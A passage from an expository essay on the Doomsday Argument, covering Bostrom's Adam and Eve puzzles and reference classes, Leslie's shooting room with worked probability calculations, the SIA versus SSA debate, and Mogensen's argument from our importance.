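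In the next story, Adam wants to avoid hunting. He and Eve now have a method of conceiving that never fails, and they firmly intend to use it unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The prior probability of a deer is 1 in 10,000. But if no deer comes, there will be two billion people, and Adam's early position again has a likelihood of 1 in a billion. His odds on a deer therefore go from 9,999 to 1 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour. In a third story, the couple "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam shuffled earlier that morning by intending to conceive unless it is the card they want, so they seem to control the past as well.

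These stories require that only two people have existed so far, but Bostrom also describes a scenario that humanity could carry out. In 2100, a world government learns that a dangerous gamma-ray burst has a 90 per cent chance of occurring. It resolves that if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans by a million. Under SSA, the probability of the burst falls to about 1 in 110,000.

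Bostrom argues that none of this gives anyone paranormal powers. Adam has reason to expect a deer, but it doesn't follow that a deer will come. An observer outside the reference class, who knew the same facts about Adam and the local deer, would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If Adam had tried his scheme, almost certainly no deer would have appeared, because his intentions have no effect on deer. He would have been rational but wrong, and Bostrom compares him to the ten prisoners in red cells, who follow a good rule and lose their bets because their situation is unusual.

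This removes the apparent magic, but Adam's confidence is still hard to accept. Even if the outside observer told him everything she knows about deer, and he told her that he is one of the first two humans, which she already knows, their odds would still differ by a factor of about a billion. Bostrom regards cases like this as puzzles that a better theory can handle, perhaps by restricting the reference class. A critic could instead treat them as refutations. That seems right for SSA with all humans in the reference class, the version the Doomsday Argument uses, but it doesn't rule out every rule of this kind.

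### Why Bostrom finds the argument inconclusive

Bostrom's own improved theory divides each observer's life into short stretches called observer-moments. Each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. One person can therefore belong to different reference classes at different times, depending on what she knows.

In the Incubator case, one person is created each day, up to a total of ten if a coin lands tails or a hundred if it lands heads. In the morning, you don't know which cell you are in. Your chance of being in cell 7 is 1 in 10 if the coin landed tails and 1 in 100 if it landed heads. At noon you learn that you are in cell 7. If all the observer-moments in the dungeon belong to one reference class, your credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 10/11.

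But you could also put yourself in a class with only those afternoon observer-moments who know their cell number and still don't know how the coin landed. Anyone in cells 11 to 100 knows the coin landed heads, so they are not in this class. One tenth of its members are in cell 7 whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the likelihoods are equal and your credence in tails is 1/2.

Bostrom answers the worry that you have ignored the news about your cell by arguing that something else changed at noon. In the morning you knew that you didn't know your cell number, and by the afternoon that was no longer true. He thinks a reasonable person may treat this difference as relevant. If so, the amnesia argument is weaker than it seemed, because someone who relearns her birth rank needn't keep the likelihoods she used while she didn't know it.

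The same choice arises for human history. Any people with ranks above 200 billion will know that early doom didn't happen. If our reference class includes them, the optimist from the worked example raises her credence in early doom from 0.05 to 0.98. If it excludes them, everyone in the class has a rank of at most 200 billion on either hypothesis, so her credence stays at 0.05. Bostrom suspects that rationality permits both choices. If so, the Doomsday Argument may persuade people who already favour the wider class, but others need not accept the shift.

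Bostrom doesn't think that every reference class is acceptable. If every observer-moment had a class to itself, its evidence would be certain on any theory that allowed it to exist, and SSA could no longer help cosmologists choose between theories of a very large universe. The class has to be wide enough to avoid this, but Bostrom doesn't think that this requirement picks out a single correct class. Eckhardt had objected that nothing about a person's birth determines which group they are a random member of. Bostrom agrees, and leaves part of the choice to the person doing the reasoning.

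## Two tests of the disagreement: the shooting room and the chance of existing

If people can rationally choose different reference classes, as Bostrom suspects, arguing about general principles probably won't settle the dispute. Two puzzles make the disagreement easier to check. In the shooting room, a pair of dice fixes the chance of disaster, which gives a known probability to test the sampling assumption against. The other puzzle concerns the chance that a person exists at all, and it poses a greater problem for Eckhardt.

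### The shooting room and the betting crowd

Leslie devised the shooting room thought experiment, in which an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two fair dice. If they show double sixes, he shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise he frees that person and calls in nine new people, then 90, then 900, and so on until double sixes come up, which happens eventually with probability 1. If they first come up in the third round, 100 people have played and the last 90 die. Once the game reaches a second round, the last group is always 90 per cent of all the players. The puzzle is whether someone in the room who is waiting for the roll has a 1 in 36 or a 90 per cent risk of being shot.

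Leslie meant the story to support the Doomsday Argument. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) explain the connection in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*. If a population keeps multiplying until disaster strikes, most of the people who ever live belong to the last generation, so each person should apparently expect to be in it.

In 1997 Eckhardt replaced the bullets with money, because the threat of death complicates the question of how to bet. Each player bets $100 that the dice will not show double sixes. He called this version the betting crowd and gave it a chapter in his 2013 book. The house can truthfully announce in advance that at least 90 per cent of players will lose, yet each player has a very good bet.

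Eckhardt answers that a player's risk of losing is 1 in 36. The dice aren't affected by how many people are in the room or how many the house will call later. Most players lose because the game stops at the first loss, when the latest group is always the largest. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* quotes his diagnosis that, before losing, it is "an error to consider yourself a random or typical player". If a player about to bet were a random draw from everyone who ever plays, their chance of losing would be at least 90 per cent, which is impossible with fair dice.

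### A game of at most ten rounds

The arithmetic is easiest to check if the executioner stops after ten rounds and frees the last group if they survive. Write g_n for the size of the group in round n. The chance of reaching round n is (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹, because every earlier roll must have been harmless. Over the ten rounds,

expected players = Σ g_n × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 778.5 million

expected deaths = Σ g_n × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/36 ≈ 21.6 million

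Each term in the second sum is 1/36 of the matching term in the first, so expected deaths divided by expected players is exactly 1/36. Changing the group sizes or the number of rounds doesn't affect this ratio. Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023) get the same result in *The Snake Eyes Paradox* for a version in which the groups double.

Someone could instead work out the fraction of players who die in each possible game and average those fractions:

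(1/36) × 1 + Σ (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1/36) × 0.9 ≈ 0.22, with n running from 2 to 10

Games in which nobody dies add nothing to this sum. The two calculations use different sampling rules. Dividing expected deaths by expected players gives every player equal weight, so a game with a billion players counts for far more than an equally probable game with ten. This is like running the game many times and picking a random name from the combined list of players. Averaging the fractions is like picking a game first and then a player from it, which gives each person in a small game a better chance of selection. The second method follows from SSA if there is only one game and its players make up the whole reference class.

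Splitting up the expected players shows what happened to the 90 per cent:

| | Expected players | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Games that end in double sixes | 24.0 million | 21.6 million |
| Games in which everyone survives | 754.5 million | 0 |
| All games | 778.5 million | 21.6 million |

Ninety per cent of the players in fatal games die. But a player waiting for the roll doesn't know whether her game is fatal, and about 97 per cent of the expected players are in games that nobody loses.

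SSA has a bigger problem when a player knows which round she is in. Suppose she counts 90 people and works out that this is round three. If the dice now show double sixes, the game will have had 100 players in all. If they don't, it will have at least 1,000 and probably many more. If the reference class contains only players, SSA makes her position so much more probable in the smaller game that she should be about 90 per cent confident of double sixes, even though she can see that the dice are fair.

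A defender of SSA can avoid this by adding everyone the executioner *could* have called, as long as those people exist anyway. The player's chance of being in the third group is then the same whatever the next roll shows, and her risk returns to 1 in 36. This doesn't work if later players exist only if earlier ones survive. Human births depend on earlier survival in the same way, so the shooting room is a stronger objection to SSA in the version closest to our own situation.

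### Removing the limit

Without a limit, each round adds almost ten times as much to the expected number of players as the round before. The expected numbers of players and deaths are both infinite, so dividing one by the other no longer gives an answer.

Bartha and Hitchcock therefore follow one man, George, who belongs to an infinite population. Everyone has a secret draft number, and the executioner calls people in that order. Their result depends on countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of at least one event in an endless list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. George can't then think every draft number equally probable. If each had probability zero, they would add up to zero, and if each had the same positive probability, they would add up to infinity. He has to give more weight to early numbers, but it doesn't matter how he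 does it:

P(George dies) = Σ P(George is in group n) × P(the game reaches round n) × 1/36 = P(George plays) × 1/36

So his risk, given that he plays, is 1/36. His mother, Tracy, who hears on the news that the game has ended, should also put his risk at 1/36, because the game was certain to end and she learns nothing from hearing that it did.

Favouring early draft numbers seems arbitrary, so Bartha and Hitchcock also try the calculation without countable additivity, giving every number the same infinitesimal chance. George's risk is still 1/36, but Tracy's figure becomes 0.9. Both can be right because George's being called is now overwhelming evidence of a long game. Given that he plays, the probability that the game ever ends drops from 1 to 5/162, about 3 per cent, and multiplying this by Tracy's 0.9 gives George's 1/36.

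*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* rejects both solutions. If everyone in the population shares the same bias towards early numbers, a bookmaker can offer them bets that each considers fair and be certain to profit from them as a group. Without countable additivity, a player can hold a credence of 1/36 while knowing that the game will end and that her credence will then be 0.9. This violates Reflection, the principle that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. The paper raises the same objection to Eckhardt's remark that players shouldn't consider themselves random "until the game series is over", since this seems to let them move to 0.9 afterwards.

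That is a fair criticism of how he handled the unlimited game, but it doesn't affect his answer for the ten-round game. In that version, a player has about a 3 per cent chance of learning that her game was fatal, and 0.9 times that chance is 1/36, as Reflection requires. The paper itself traces the paradox to the infinite expected number of players. With these group sizes, the paradox arises only if each group has at least a 1 in 10 chance of survival. Since nobody could supply the players for an unlimited game, the ten-round version seems the better guide to what real people should believe.

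### Does determinism matter?

Leslie replied that the shooting room differs from our situation because its outcome is undetermined. A player should trust the 1 in 36 if nothing yet fixes how the dice will fall. But if the process is fully deterministic, he thought "you must expect disaster", since disaster comes to more than 90 per cent of those who are ever in your position.

Eckhardt answered that determinism is irrelevant to statistical inference. Ordinary gambling supports him, since the order of a shuffled deck is already fixed, but you should still give the ace of spades a 1 in 52 chance of being on top. Likewise, if the executioner had rolled the dice ten times yesterday and written down the results, the calculations for the ten-round game would be the same. Bartha and Hitchcock add that a player who learns that the dice are deterministic hasn't learned that they are determined to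 show double sixes. They describe an exception, in which the executioner knows when the game will end and rigs the draft so that George is certain to play. But George's risk changes there because the executioner used the result to select him, not because of determinism alone.

In a mailing list message titled *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, Hanson (1996) called the appeal to non-determinism "sloppy thinking". He considered the shooting room a clear counterexample to the Doomsday Argument, but allowed that the argument might still apply to us because we don't know the odds we face. To model this ignorance, he imagined players who can't tell whether the game ends on double sixes, a 1 in 36 chance, or on any double, a 1 in 6 chance. He suspected that players who could see the size of their group should lean towards the more dangerous rule, as Leslie would expect.

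Whether players who don't know the odds should favor the more dangerous rule depends again on the sampling. Suppose the two rules are equally probable at first and you find yourself in the third group. If the executioner draws players from a fixed pool of people, the probability of the safer rule rises to about 0.58, because two groups had to survive before yours could play. If you apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to the players alone, the probability of the dangerous rule rises to about 0.81. So not knowing the odds isn't enough by itself to produce a doomsday shift.

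### The chance of existing

Eckhardt's critique is weaker on why anyone has a birth rank at all. To keep the optimist's probability at 0.05, a critic can say that my rank had the same probability, c, whatever the total number of humans, N. But if that holds for every rank, my total probability of having any rank is N × c. This total can't exceed 1 with 200 trillion humans, so c is at most 1 in 200 trillion. With 200 billion humans, the total is then at most 1 in 1,000, and in the remaining cases I presumably don't exist.

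One response is to accept that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people. That is SIA, which multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. Sampling from all humans then divides by the same number, and the doomsday shift disappears:

| | Odds, early doom to late doom | Probability of early doom |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| After allowing for one's existence | 1 to 19,000 | 0.00005 |
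| After learning that one's rank is 60 billion | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |

In his annotated list of papers, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom credits Dennis Dieks with the idea but says that Dieks's original paper didn't show that the cancellation was exact. Kopf, Krtous and Page showed this in 1994, and Ken Olum later wrote the fullest defence of the idea.

The other response is that my birth rank was not randomly drawn. If I could have been born only as the child my parents had, every other rank has probability zero for me, and adding more people at the end of history doesn't increase my chance of existing. This fits Eckhardt's account of birth ranks and lets him reject random sampling without adopting SIA.

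It is less useful for Bostrom's amnesiac, who has forgotten her rank and thinks every rank equally likely for each possible total. If she is to give early doom a probability of 0.05 after relearning any rank up to 200 billion, then by the rules of probability she must start at about 0.00005, which is the SIA figure. Eckhardt could say that she is not justified in treating the ranks as equally likely, but he would then need to say what someone who doesn't know her rank should believe.

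Olum defends SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to fill ten numbered rooms or a thousand. If she picks volunteers at random from a huge pool, being picked is evidence for a thousand rooms. Finding yourself in one of the first ten then brings you back to even odds. If she had instead promised you a place whichever way the coin landed, finding yourself in one of the first ten would favour ten rooms by 100 to 1. The Doomsday Argument needs something like this promise. But she can't promise places to a thousand people when there may be only ten rooms, and Olum sees no reason to think that we were guaranteed to exist when most later humans were not.

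He also points to an odd jump in Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Before you look at your room number, they give heads a probability of one half even if heads would create only one person, but zero if it would create nobody. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people created on heads shrinks.

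### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable, but hardly anyone thinks they should take this advice.

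Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were about equally probable before anyone considered the number of observers. If both kinds of universe existed and we didn't know which we were in, we would bet on the kind with a trillion times as many people. He thinks we should treat merely possible universes the same way.

He softens this by suggesting that theories with enormous populations may deserve low priors. He compares them to the offer of a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises $10 tomorrow. You would probably refuse, and still refuse if he promised $10 million, so your trust in him must fall at least as fast as the offer grows. If a theory's prior falls in proportion to the size of its universe, the penalty cancels the trillion-fold advantage and the physicists need their experiment after all.

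This is hard to combine with the reply to the Doomsday Argument. If the optimist applied the same penalty to large human populations, it would cancel the weight SIA gives to late doom, and learning her birth rank would once again take her to 0.98. Olum needs to apply the penalty to cosmological theories but not to forecasts of human numbers. There may be a reason to treat them differently, since we estimate the human future from particular dangers such as war and disease, but in Bostrom's story the physicists have also already weighed their evidence.

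Monton offered another solution. As with his house in Lexington, a location can serve the same purpose as a birth rank. If the philosopher is a random draw from all observers, she is a trillion times more likely to be in her particular place in the smaller universe than in the larger one, which cancels the effect of SIA. In his annotated list, Bostrom objects that everyone finds themselves somewhere, so everyone would have the same reason to favour the smaller universe, regardless of what was special about their evidence.

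### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

The dispute has since reached the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) rejects the original argument but proposes a successor based on how important we are instead of when we were born.

His objection to the original builds on Monton's. I know that I am here now, and that exactly one person is here now whether doom comes early or late. Under SSA, this favours early doom by just enough to cancel the shift towards late doom under SIA. My location also implies that I was born before anyone who will exist only if doom comes late. Nothing else about my birth rank bears on the question, so learning the exact number afterwards adds nothing. In Mogensen's terms, my location "screens off" my rank, just as a witness's full statement makes a vague summary of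 it redundant. This restores the optimist to 0.05 only if she accepts SIA. If she doesn't, her location has already taken her to 0.98, and learning her rank doesn't change that.

The successor argument starts from the view, which Mogensen takes from Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit, that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period. People alive now may be able to change the odds of extinction, and if humanity survives, nobody later will have as much at stake. Suppose ten billion people live in this period, and that humanity will number either 100 billion in all (early doom) or 100 trillion (late doom). A random human then has a 1 in 10 chance of being this important under early doom, and a 1 in 10,000 chance under late doom. The first chance is again a thousand times the second, which raises a 5 per cent probability of early doom to about 98 per cent.

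Mogensen argues that his own objection doesn't remove this shift. Knowing that I am here now doesn't tell me that I am important, so my location doesn't screen off my importance. SIA can't cancel the shift either, because my location has already offset SIA's effect. He suggests that we could still avoid the shift by becoming much less confident that we can influence the long-run future, since we would then be no more important than the people who come after us. He leans towards that response, but leaves open whether it would make reducing extinction risk a lower priority.

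His own figures suggest a simpler way to avoid the problem. By his account, I already know from my location that I am among the first 100 billion humans. Ten billion of those live in the dangerous period whether doom comes early or late. Given what I already know, my chance of being important is therefore 1 in 10 on both hypotheses, so learning that I am important leaves the probability of early doom at 5 per cent.
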